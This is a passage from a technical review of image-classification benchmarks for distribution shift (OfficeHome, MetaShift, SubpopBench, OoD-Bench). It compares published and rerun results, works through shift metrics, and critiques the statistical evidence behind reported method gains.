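| Clipart | 52.4 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Product | 75.8 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Real-World | 76.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Average | 66.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 67.3 |

In DomainBed, CORAL leads on all four styles and by 2.2 points on average. In the rerun, it leads by 0.2 points on average and loses on Real-World. The 2.2-point lead is much larger than the reported margins of error on these averages (0.2 or 0.3 points), but those margins measure only chance variation within one set-up, and the rerun used a different one. DomainBed searched at random for good settings for each method, whereas Chen and Seghouane used the same batch size, dropout rate and label smoothing for all of them. CORAL has an extra setting, the weight of its penalty, so it may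 gain more from a search than ERM does.

The same rerun included six other specialised methods with published OfficeHome scores. Their names serve only as labels here:

| Method | Published | 2026 rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 68.9 | 65.3 | −3.6 |
| CORAL | 68.7 | 67.3 | −1.4 |
| ADRMX | 68.3 | 66.6 | −1.7 |
| SagNet | 68.1 | 64.8 | −3.3 |
| SelfReg | 67.9 | 67.2 | −0.7 |
| EQRM | 67.5 | 67.4 | −0.1 |
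| RDM | 67.3 | 68.0 | +0.7 |
| ERM | 66.5 | 67.1 | +0.6 |

The published scores span 2.4 points, and rerunning the methods changed them by 1.5 points on average. URM drops from first place to seventh, RDM rises from seventh to first, and ERM moves from last to fifth. The table omits ARM because its published and rerun rows in the paper are identical to the last decimal, so one is probably a copy of the other. Yeom and colleagues list ARM at 64.8%, not 67.0%.

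Other recent papers also disagree. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report CORAL at 66.0%, behind ERM at 66.6%. They report invariant risk minimisation at 58.2%, while Yeom and colleagues report it at 64.3%. Both figures are below ERM, which is unsurprising because the dataset has no deliberately added cue for the method to remove. But they differ by about six points, which is more than any gap between ERM and CORAL.

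A lead of one or two points on OfficeHome is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, unless the same team ran both methods and tuned them equally. The differences between styles are much more stable. In all four columns of the first table, Clipart is the hardest style, with scores 24 to 26 points below those for the easiest.

### Recent results with the same network

Methods from 2026 that use a ResNet-50 score around 69% to 71%. Yeom and colleagues report 70.9% for RC-ALIGN. To simulate the test during training, RC-ALIGN hides one of the training styles, adapts the network on the others, and then updates the original network according to how well the adapted one does on the hidden style. During adaptation, it also pulls each image's features towards the average for the same class in other styles. A table of computing requirements in the same paper lists RC-ALIGN at 73.0% "on OfficeHome",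 but this figure matches its average over four datasets.

Chen and Seghouane's method, CPCNet, reaches 69.3%. It looks for a single set of axes along which the features are uncorrelated in every training style. CPCNet beats ERM by 2.2 points in the same rerun, which is more informative than a comparison with older published scores, but the two methods were not tuned equally. Chen and Seghouane tried 24 combinations of CPCNet's own settings and kept the best. They apparently chose it by test accuracy, because its score in the search, an average of 69.5% over four datasets, is the same as the final test result. The 24 combinations average 68.8%, almost the same as ERM's 68.7%.

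Several older methods have published scores close to or above RC-ALIGN's. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, reached 70.6% in 2021. EoA, which also averages weights and then combines several networks, reached 72.5% in 2022, and Yeom and colleagues list iDAG at 71.8%. These figures give little sign of progress with this network since 2022. They do not show that methods have got worse, because they come from different set-ups and six of the seven specialised methods in the rerun fell short of their published scores.

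Changing the network brings a larger gain. Nguyen and colleagues list plain ERM at 72.2% with DeiT-S, a small transformer, which is 5.6 points above ERM's score with a ResNet-50. Their own method reaches 76.1% with the same transformer. Networks such as CLIP are pretrained on far more images from the web, and those images may already include the hidden style.

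## MetaShift: natural photographs grouped by context

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) has the background labels that OfficeHome lacks because it draws on Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 everyday photographs in which annotators named the objects in each scene. Liang and Zou used these names to sort the photographs of each class by what else appears in them, so that cats near sinks form one set and cats on sofas another. Researchers can then train on some contexts and test on others, and each choice of contexts gives a different benchmark.

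### From object tags to a distance

Liang and Zou handle one class at a time. For cats, the procedure is:

1. Take every photograph with the tag "cat". For each other tag, put the cat photographs that also have that tag into a candidate subset, such as "cat with sink". Discard subsets below a minimum size, for example 25 photographs.
2. Treat each remaining subset as a node in a graph. Link two subsets *X* and *Y* with a weight equal to their overlap coefficient, overlap(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / min(|*X*|, |*Y*|), and remove weak links, for example those below 0.1.
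3. Give each node a position by spectral embedding, which places strongly linked nodes close together.
4. Take the straight-line distance between two positions as the distance *d* between the two subsets.

If 100 cat photographs show a sink, 40 show a tap and 30 show both, the overlap coefficient is 30/40 = 0.75. The formula divides by the size of the smaller subset, so a small subset contained in a larger one gets the maximum weight of 1.

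Spectral embedding chooses positions *xᵢ* that minimise

Σ *Aᵢⱼ* ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖²,

where *Aᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between nodes *i* and *j*. On its own, this would put every node at the same point. Two constraints prevent that: the positions must average to zero, and the coordinates must be uncorrelated and have a fixed overall size. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. Liang and Zou prefer this distance to the overlap coefficient because it also reflects a subset's neighbours. "Cat with sink" and "cat with towel" might share no photographs, yet they would end up close together if both overlapped heavily with "cat with toilet".

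The distance depends only on which tags occur together, not on what the photographs look like, but it still orders shifts sensibly within a task. Liang and Zou ran four two-class tasks at four distances each, and in every task ERM's accuracy fell with each increase in distance. Distances from different tasks are not comparable. At distances between 1.42 and 1.44, ERM scored 70.2% on trucks, 72.9% on horses and 24.0% on dogs. Under the constraints as written, no two nodes could be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, but the reported distances go up to 1.52, so the code presumably scales the positions differently.

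The full collection has 12,868 subsets in 410 classes, with an average of 31.4 subsets per class and 200.4 photographs per subset. Most of the 1,853 contexts are objects, but 37 are general settings such as "indoor" or "rainy", and 114 are attributes such as colour. The number of subsets depends on the version and the minimum subset size. MetaShift's *Getting Started* documentation describes a file of 17,938 subsets, of which 13,543 have more than 25 photographs.

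### Dogs near shelves

The first experiment tests domain generalisation. Liang and Zou trained networks to tell cats from dogs and tested them on 129 photographs of dogs near shelves. The cats in the training photographs were always on sofas or beds, and only the dogs' contexts varied between training sets. Each training set had 400 photographs in total.

Liang and Zou used an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and compared ERM with IRM, CORAL, GroupDRO and CDANN. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the highest loss, and CDANN, like DANN, trains features that do not reveal the domain. All five ran with DomainBed's default settings, not with a separate search for each method. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at three of the four distances:

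| Contexts of the training dogs | *d* | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, bed | 0.44 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Bench, bike | 1.12 | 35.7 | 38.0 | 43.4 | 48.1 | 38.0 |
| Boat, surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |

At the remaining distance, 0.71, the training dogs were near bags and boxes, and ERM scored 60.5%.

At the largest distance, ERM classified 98 of the 129 dogs as cats, whereas random guessing would get about 50% right. Failure to recognise dogs in a new setting would not obviously explain such a strong bias towards "cat". The bias probably comes from the training data, in which every cat is indoors on furniture and the dogs are on boats and surfboards. Labelling every indoor animal a cat would be correct for nearly all the training images but wrong for a dog near a shelf.

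The task therefore contains both a spurious correlation and an unseen context, and both change with *d*. At *d* = 0.44, cats and dogs are both indoors and share the context "bed", so the setting is a weak cue to the label. As more of the training dogs are outdoors, they become less like the test dogs and the setting becomes a better cue. A fall in accuracy could come from either change. Once all the training dogs are outdoors, few if any training photographs contradict the indoor cue, so it is harder to unlearn than colour in Colored-MNIST, which contradicts the label in 15% of the training images.

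Liang and Zou's task with bowls and cups shows the same pattern. The training bowls appear with fruit and trays, and the test cups appear with coffee. When the training cups appear near toilets and boxes, ERM scores only 27.6%, perhaps because the test cups' surroundings look more like those of the training bowls.

A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. Liang and Zou trained a network on 26 subsets of cats and dogs and recorded how each training step changed the loss on every subset. Training on indoor cats tended to hurt performance on indoor dogs, and vice versa. When they left cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees out of training, the network still classified 98.1% and 96.6% of them correctly, respectively. They conclude that these subsets are easy, but a network that used the setting as a cue would also get them right, because a cat near a faucet is probably indoors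 and a dog with a frisbee is probably outdoors.

The test set contains only dogs, so accuracy can't show whether a network relies on the indoor cue or generally prefers to answer "cat". A test on cats near shelves would have helped, because a network that relied on the indoor cue should do very well on them.

### How much 129 photographs can show

At *d* = 1.12, CORAL beats ERM by 12.4 points, or 16 photographs (62 correct against 46). Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 129, so each probably comes from a single trained network rather than an average over several.

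An accuracy *p* measured on *n* photographs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is the typical error from the random choice of test photographs. It is 4.2 points for ERM and 4.4 for CORAL. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 6.1 points, and a 95% interval for CORAL's lead would run from about 0.5 to 24 points.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both networks classified the same photographs and would tend to fail on the same hard ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how many photographs only one network got right, which can't be determined from the published accuracies. If there were 64, roughly the number expected if their errors were independent, CORAL would have won 40 and ERM 24, and two equally good networks would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. If there were only 30,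 the split would be 23 to 7, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

Even a real difference between these two networks would not show that CORAL is the better method. CORAL was the best of four rival methods at one of four distances, and another training run could have produced a different network. In two similar experiments, ERM scored higher. Liang and Zou repeated the test with ten animal classes, and at *d* = 1.12 CORAL scored 37.3% and ERM 44.8%. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a 50-layer network, averaged three runs, and reported 47.6% for CORAL and 52.1% for ERM at the same distance.

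Liang and Zou conclude that no method wins consistently when the shift is large. Their results match this, since the winners at the largest distance in the four tasks are IRM, GroupDRO, CDANN and IRM again. But noise alone would produce such changes. The standard error on each difference is about six points, so a method that was truly five points better than another would still score lower in about one comparison in five. The results are therefore too noisy to tell whether the methods are equally good or one of them has a modest, steady advantage. The test would need about 800 photographs to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, which would make a five-point lead distinguishable from noise.

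The same caution applies to the paper's finding that ERM is best when the shift is small. ERM comes first at the smallest distance in all four tasks, which would have about a 1 in 625 chance of happening if all five methods were equally good. But it beats the runner-up by only one to three photographs in each. This is a reason to use ERM, the simplest method, when the shift is small, but it is little evidence that the other methods do harm.

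The drop in accuracy from the shift is far larger than the noise. ERM classified 109 of the dogs correctly at the smallest distance and 31 at the largest. At the two largest distances, none of the five methods reached 50% accuracy.

### A shrinking minority

The second experiment tests subpopulation shift. Liang and Zou used the general tags "indoor" and "outdoor" to divide photographs of cats and dogs into four groups. In the training set, indoor cats and outdoor dogs are the majority, and outdoor cats and indoor dogs are the minority. The training set stays at 1,700 photographs while the minority's share falls from 12% to 6% and then to 1%. At 1%, only about 17 photographs are exceptions to the link between setting and animal. The test set has 576 photographs, divided equally among the groups.

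ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% at a 12% share to 70.1% at 6% and 56.2% at 1%. Its average accuracy fell much less, from 84.0% to 75.9%. CDANN had the highest worst-group accuracy at 12% (75.0%) and 1% (62.5%), and IRM and GroupDRO tied for the highest at 6% (71.5%).

Each test group has 144 photographs, so CDANN's 6.3-point lead at 1% amounts to nine photographs, about one standard error if the two networks' mistakes were independent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four noisy estimates, which tends to make it lower than the true accuracy on the hardest group. Liang and Zou write that the specialised methods typically beat ERM on this measure. Across the three shares, those methods beat ERM in seven of twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in four.

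The case for specialised methods is better when the minority is very small. Liang and Zou ran two variants of the experiment, one with ten animal classes and one with photographs from COCO, another collection with object labels. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, with a 1% minority:

| Method | Cats and dogs | Ten classes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.2 | 33.9 | 45.2 |
| IRM | 52.8 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
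| GroupDRO | 57.6 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| CORAL | 59.7 | 38.6 | 56.5 |
| CDANN | 62.5 | 56.7 | 52.7 |

GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN beat ERM in all three columns. If the test groups are about as big as in the two-class version, CDANN's 22.8-point lead with ten classes is too large for sampling error alone to explain. The three columns are not independent, though, because the ten-class version is built around the cat-and-dog task and Visual Genome took its photographs from COCO.

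The ERM baseline also differs slightly from plain ERM. Liang and Zou note that DomainBed's code oversamples small domains during training. This may have helped ERM in the experiment with a shrinking minority, so the specialised methods could have a larger advantage over plain ERM.

### Shared photographs and noisy tags

A photograph of a dog on grass with a frisbee belongs to both "dog with grass" and "dog with frisbee". Multiplying the average subset size by the number of subsets gives about 2.6 million entries, but the cleaned version of Visual Genome has 113,018 photographs, so each one appears in about 23 subsets on average. These subsets can belong to different classes, since a photograph of a cat on a sofa can count as a picture of either.

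Because a photograph can have several context tags, it can end up in both the training and test subsets. Liang and Zou remove any test photograph from the training set, which prevents leakage but can discard much of the training data. *$A^2$* (2026), a study of image networks trained without labels, uses an eight-class version called MetaShift Animals. It assigns half of each class's contexts to training and half to testing. After shared photographs were removed, 3,690 remained for training and 10,829 for testing. With a random split of contexts, a photograph with two tags would stay in the training set only if both fell on the training side, which happens about a quarter of the time. With three tags, the chance is about an eighth. The remaining training photographs probably show simpler scenes than the test photographs, which adds an unintended shift.

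The tags also contain errors, and a missing tag does not prove that an object is absent. Liang and Zou argue that this makes the tasks more realistic, because a real collection of "indoor" dog photographs would probably include some outdoor ones. That is a fair defence of noise in training data, but noise does more harm in a test set. If 5% of the animals in a group have the wrong label, a perfect classifier scores 95% on it, and if some "outdoor" cats are really indoors, accuracy on that group no longer measures performance on outdoor cats alone. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) left MetaShift out of *SwordBench*, their benchmark for removing concepts from image networks, because they found mislabelled cats and dogs, and photographs without the context object. Such errors can't explain a fall from 84.4% to 24.0%, but they could easily matter for a gap of two or three points between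 methods.

### Several datasets called MetaShift

Because MetaShift is a way of making datasets, a column headed "MetaShift" in a results table can refer to any of several tasks.

SubpopBench uses the version of the indoor and outdoor task that the MetaShift documentation calls "unmixed". The code for the task also produces a "mixed" version, which reproduces Liang and Zou's experiment, with a chosen minority share in training and a balanced test set. The "unmixed" version keeps the four groups in separate folders for other uses. Its training folder holds only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and its test folder only outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

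Yang and colleagues evidently did not keep that division, because every group occurs in their training data. The smallest group has 196 of the 2,276 training photographs (8.6%), and the largest has 789. Another 349 photographs are used for validation and 874 for testing. The three sets are almost exactly 65%, 10% and 25% of the total, which suggests that they pooled the folders and split the photographs at random. If so, the groups have about the same proportions in training and testing, and the task measures subpopulation shift only through worst-group accuracy. The task is also milder than the original, because the two minority groups must make up at least 17% of the training set, compared with 12% or less in Liang and Zou's experiment.

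Sampling error remains a problem in this version. If the test set has the same proportions, its smallest group would have only about 75 photographs, and an accuracy near 82% would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because the test photographs stay the same. *LADDER* (2024), a method for finding the kinds of image on which a classifier fails, also uses the "unmixed" version.

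Other papers use the shelf task but change its test set. Yao and colleagues test on 306 dogs and 235 cats near shelves and report the accuracy for whichever animal does worse. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, use the same contexts as the *d* = 1.12 experiment, with 1,123 training photographs. They divide the shelf photographs into 81 for validation and 460 for testing. These are ERM's scores under the different set-ups:

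| Version | Test photographs | Measure | ERM, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, *d* = 1.12 | 129 dogs near shelves | Accuracy | 35.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, *d* = 1.12 | 306 dogs and 235 cats near shelves | Worst group | 52.1 |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 259 dogs and 201 cats near shelves | Worst group | 64.1 |
| Liang and Zou, 12% minority | 576, indoors and outdoors | Worst group | 71.5 |
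| Liang and Zou, 1% minority | 576, indoors and outdoors | Worst group | 56.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, SubpopBench | 874, indoors and outdoors | Worst group | 82.1 |

The first three rows have the same training contexts, yet ERM's score ranges from 35.7% to 64.1%. Adding cats to the test set cannot explain the increase, because a worst-group score is never higher than the accuracy on dogs alone. Larger networks and more training data are more likely causes.

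The set-up can also change whether a method appears to help. Yao and colleagues developed LISA, which blends pairs of training images, usually with the same label but from different domains, so that the domain becomes a less reliable cue. In their experiment, LISA beats ERM by 2.1 points at *d* = 1.12. Yazdan Parast and colleagues, who took LISA's score from an earlier paper, report 59.8%, which is 4.3 points below ERM in their comparison.

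The version with 81 validation photographs is no longer strict domain generalisation either, because all 81 show shelves, which are the test context. DFR retrains the network's last layer on these photographs, and HSFM uses the hardest of them to adjust the features on which it retrains that layer. DFR scores 72.8% and HSFM 77.2%, but both learned from photographs of the test context, and Liang and Zou's networks did not. Even using the validation set only to choose between trained networks is imprecise, because it contains just 34 cats and each one changes the accuracy on cats by almost three points.

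## Measuring which kind of shift a dataset contains

MetaShift's shelf and indoor/outdoor tasks test different things, and Colored-MNIST and OfficeHome have even less in common. Researchers have proposed several ways to compare such datasets on a common scale. SubpopBench's scheme counts how often recorded labels and attributes occur together. OoD-Bench needs no attribute labels, because it trains a network to find whatever differs between the training and test images.

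### Splitting a prediction into three terms

Yang and colleagues treat an image *x* as a combination of core features *c*, which represent the label, and attributes *a*, such as colour or background. They start from Bayes' theorem:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*) / P(*x*).

Since *x* consists of *c* and *a*, P(*x* | *y*) equals P(*c* | *y*) P(*a* | *y*, *c*), and P(*x*) equals P(*c*) P(*a* | *c*). Substituting both gives

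P(*y* | *x*) = [P(*c* | *y*) / P(*c*)] × [P(*a* | *y*, *c*) / P(*a* | *c*)] × P(*y*).

The three factors are a core-feature term, an attribute term and a class term. The attribute term is above 1 when the attribute is more common with label *y* than among all images with the same core features.

Colored-MNIST is a good example because all its probabilities are known. When the two training domains are pooled in equal amounts, the probability that a red image of a 7 has label 1 is the product of three terms. The core features here are those of a digit from 5 to 9, which appear in 75% of images with label 1 and 50% of all images, so the core term is 1.5. Red occurs in 85% of images with label 1 and 67.5% of all images of digits 5 to 9, so the attribute term is 1.26. The class term is 0.5, which makes the probability of label 1 about 0.94.

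In the reversed test domain, the core and class terms stay the same, but the attribute term falls to 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 and the product to 0.25. A network that had learned the training probabilities perfectly would predict label 1 with 94% confidence but be correct only 25% of the time.

The formula can explain less when the core features completely determine the label. The attribute term is then always 1 for the correct label, because the label adds no information beyond the core features. A clear photograph of a cat comes close to this case. For MetaShift, the formula therefore describes a network that has learned the core features imperfectly, rather than real uncertainty about which animal is shown.

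A change in the class term usually changes the core term too, because P(*c*) depends on the mix of classes. Yang and colleagues still set the core term aside, assuming that core features behave the same way in training and testing. Comparing two labels for the same image avoids the dependence on class mix, because P(*c*) is the same for both and cancels out.

The assumption of stable core features holds by construction in Colored-MNIST, where the digits are the same in every domain. It is more doubtful for photographs, because a cat on a sofa is probably asleep more often than a cat in a garden, so the animal's own appearance changes with the setting.

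When an image has several attributes, Yang and colleagues multiply together one term per attribute, which assumes the attributes are independent, but MetaShift's tags clearly are not. Suppose cats are nine times as likely as dogs to be indoors, and every indoor photograph also shows a sofa. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, an indoor setting should make "cat" 90% likely. Treating "indoors" and "sofa" as independent counts the same evidence twice and raises this to almost 99%.

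### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues define four basic shifts by what changes in the attribute and class terms:

| Type | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is much more common with one label than overall: P(*a* \| *y*, *c*) ≫ P(*a* \| *c*) | The two probabilities are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much more common than another: P(*a* \| *y*, *c*) ≫ P(*a*′ \| *y*, *c*) | The two values are equally common |
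| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another: P(*y*) ≫ P(*y*′) | The two labels are equally common |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values never occur: P(*a* \| *y*, *c*) = 0 | Every attribute value occurs |

The list resembles an earlier one in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes spurious correlation, low-data drift (some attribute values are rare in training) and unseen data shift. The paper treats unseen data shift as the extreme case of low-data drift.

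One dataset can contain several types of shift. Yang and colleagues identify spurious correlation in four of SubpopBench's 12 datasets, attribute imbalance in seven, class imbalance in seven and attribute generalisation in three. Waterbirds has the first three types, while MetaShift has only spurious correlation.

Real test sets often don't meet the ideal conditions in the last column. In SubpopBench's version of MetaShift, the link between setting and animal apparently persists at test time, and in Colored-MNIST the correlation reverses instead of disappearing.

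OfficeHome isn't in SubpopBench, but it fits attribute generalisation if style is treated as the attribute. When Clipart is the held-out style, the training set has no clipart images for any of the 65 classes, and every test image is clipart. Spurious correlation describes this shift poorly because style is a weak predictor of an object's class. Imbalance is also minor, since the three training styles have similar numbers of images, except for Art, which has fewer.

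OfficeHome is a more extreme case of attribute generalisation than some of the datasets that Yang and colleagues put in this category. Their version of NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, removes only combinations of context and class with fewer than 75 images. A network may therefore see no sheep on rocks but plenty of other things on rocks. In Living17, the test images show unfamiliar subclasses of familiar classes of living things, and Yang and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what the attribute is. The three datasets probably require different abilities.

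### Scoring a dataset from its group counts

To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the mutual information between attribute *A* and label *Y*:

*I*(*A*; *Y*) = Σ P(*a*, *y*) log [ P(*a*, *y*) / (P(*a*) P(*y*)) ].

The mutual information *I*(*A*; *Y*) measures how much information the attribute *A* gives about the label *Y*. Its normalised form is 2*I*(*A*; *Y*) / (*H*(*A*) + *H*(*Y*)), where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a variable spreads over its possible values. The result runs from 0 for no association to 1 when each variable determines the other.

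Waterbirds has these training counts:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Land birds on land make up 73.0% of the images. If bird and background were unrelated, the share would be 76.8% × 74.1%, or 56.9%. This group therefore contributes 0.730 × log₂(0.730/0.569), or 0.261. The other three groups contribute −0.091 (land birds on water), −0.045 (water birds on land) and 0.413 (water birds on water). The four contributions add up to 0.538 bits. The entropies are 0.782 bits for the label and 0.825 bits for the background, so the normalised score is 2 × 0.538 / 1.607 = 0.67, which matches the published value.

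Yang and colleagues list the mutual information as 0.37 nats (natural logarithms) but list the entropies in bits. Recomputing the normalised score directly from these columns therefore gives 0.46, which differs from the published score. The published normalised scores are correct, because the unit cancels out when it is the same throughout.

Normalised entropy, *H*(*Y*) / log *k* for *k* classes, measures class imbalance, and the same formula measures attribute imbalance. A score of 1 means all values are equally common. Attribute generalisation is scored only as yes or no, depending on whether the test set contains a subpopulation absent from training.

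The next table compares four datasets. The Colored-MNIST row is calculated from the colour rates, not taken from a published score, and pools the two usual training domains. The last column shows how often a rule that follows only the cue would be right on the training data, and is also calculated.

| Dataset | Normalised mutual information | Normalised entropy, attribute | Normalised entropy, label | Cue-only accuracy |
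|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 95% |
| Colored-MNIST, pooled training data | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 85% |
| MetaShift, indoor/outdoor | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 69% |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 90% |

MetaShift's cue is weak by this measure, about as informative as colour would be in Colored-MNIST if colour contradicted the label in 30% of images. This may help explain why ERM does comparatively well on MetaShift.

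Two datasets can have the same score even if their cues differ in strength. CXRMultisite, for example, combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of healthy patients from the other. Its score only equals MetaShift's because pneumonia accounts for less than 2% of the images. The label varies so little that the score couldn't exceed about 0.38 even if the hospital perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

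The score also depends on how the attribute is defined. In the version of the shelf task used by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, the training set has 231 cats on sofas, 380 cats on beds, 145 dogs on benches and 367 dogs on bikes, so the context always identifies the animal. If the attribute has two values, indoors and outdoors, and benches and bikes count as outdoors, the score is 1. If it has four values, one for each context, the score is only 0.69.

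Errors in the attribute labels lower the score. If 10% of Colored-MNIST's recorded colours were wrong at random, its score would fall from 0.39 to 0.24, even though the images would be just as misleading. This could also affect MetaShift, in which Zaigrajew and colleagues found labelling errors.

Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of a correlation. Colored-MNIST's 10% training domain and its 90% test domain both score 0.53 because colour is equally informative in both, even though the test domain reverses which colour goes with which label.

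Finally, the counts can't show whether a network can detect the attribute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect most attributes in their datasets to be easy to infer. Bell and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the model.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, compare the training and test distributions directly. They assume that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere, and they look for shift in the remaining features, *z*. Let *p* be the training distribution and *q* the test distribution. Diversity shift comes from values of *z* that occur in only one of them:

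*D*_div = ½ ∫ |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*, over values where *p*(*z*) *q*(*z*) = 0.

Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels:

*D*_cor = ½ ∫ √(*p*(*z*) *q*(*z*)) Σ |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| d*z*, over values where *p*(*z*) *q*(*z*) ≠ 0.

The inner sum runs over the labels *y*. The square root reduces the weight of features that are rare in either distribution. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. A style that never occurs in training adds to diversity shift, and a colour whose correlation with the label changes adds to correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this division and relates diversity shift to the older idea of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not.

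For Colored-MNIST, both shifts can be calculated by hand. Red and green each make up half the images in every domain, so diversity shift is zero. Correlation shift equals the difference between the training and test rates at which colour contradicts the label. If that rate is 10% in a single training domain and 90% in the test domain, correlation shift is 0.8.

For photographs, no one knows *z*, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts in three steps:

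1. They train a network to tell which environment an image came from, given the image and its label. To do this well, the network has to extract features whose relation to the label differs between environments, or that occur in only one.
2. They reduce each image to eight such features and estimate how densely the training and test images fill the space of possible values.
3. They sample points in that space. Points where either density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both densities are above a second, higher threshold count towards correlation shift.

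The method's estimates of correlation shift on Colored-MNIST follow the right trend. With one training domain at 10% and test domains at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the exact shifts are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the estimates are 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. When Ye and colleagues made the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift rose from 0.00 to 0.93.

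These are their estimates for Colored-MNIST, OfficeHome and some related datasets, with standard errors:

| Dataset | Contents | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Coloured digits | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| OfficeHome | Objects in four styles | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PACS | Objects and animals in four styles | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals at several camera sites | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
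| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from several hospitals | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| CelebA | Faces, with gender as a cue to hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Animals and vehicles, with background as a cue | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New test photographs collected to match ImageNet | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most of the datasets fall close to one of the two axes, with Colored-MNIST near one and OfficeHome near the other. This division is more convincing than the exact numbers. The Camelyon17 estimate is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and one run on PACS with a different network gave 2.68. With the EfficientNet-b0 network, estimates of correlation shift on Colored-MNIST ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs of training and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000.

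OfficeHome's diversity shift of 0.17 is surprisingly low beside the 0.81 for PACS, which also consists of pictures in four styles. Similarity between OfficeHome's styles can't explain this, because the separation scores in *PAS* imply that a classifier can tell Clipart from Art about 97% of the time. One possible reason is the gap between the two thresholds in step 3. A point counts towards diversity shift only if one density is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift only if both are above 0.0005, so a point whose lower density falls between those values counts towards neither.

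The higher threshold is also hard to reach, because a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions has a peak density of only 0.00064. The measure will therefore detect correlation shift mainly where the features form tight clusters. OfficeHome's score of 0.00 is good evidence that it has no cue as strong as Colored-MNIST's, but only weak evidence that it has no misleading backgrounds.

The ImageNet-V2 score of 0.49 also calls for caution, because noise may account for some of it. The dataset has only ten images per class, and the method has to estimate a separate density for each class. Ye and colleagues take the score as a sign that a barely visible shift can still involve correlations.

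### How methods fared on each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues then ran ERM and 15 specialised methods on seven of these datasets, using a modified version of DomainBed. A method gained one point for each dataset on which it scored above ERM's margin of error and lost one for each on which it scored below that margin. Three methods in the table have not been described yet. MMD matches whole feature distributions across domains, RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, and VREx penalises differences between the losses in the training domains. Accuracies are in per cent.

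| Method | OfficeHome | Colored-MNIST | Points, four diversity datasets | Points, three correlation datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 29.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MMD | 63.8 | 50.7 | +2 | −1 |
| RSC | 62.9 | 28.6 | +2 | −1 |
| CORAL | 63.8 | 30.0 | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | 63.0 | 60.2 | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | 63.5 | 56.3 | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 63.2 | 32.5 | −1 | +1 |

No method had a positive total on both kinds of dataset. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new methods on both. They also suggest that this pattern may explain why specialised methods look no better than ERM on average.

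The recommendation is sensible, but the points are weak evidence that each method suits a particular kind of shift. CORAL gained a point on PACS for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, because ERM's margin of error there rounds to 0.0. On OfficeHome, 15 of the 16 methods scored between 62.0% and 63.8%. The only large gains over ERM in the experiment are on Colored-MNIST. On CelebA, the best methods beat ERM by 0.3 percentage points. On NICO, the best method leads ERM by 2.2 percentage points, but the standard errors of the two scores are 1.6 and 1.9 points.

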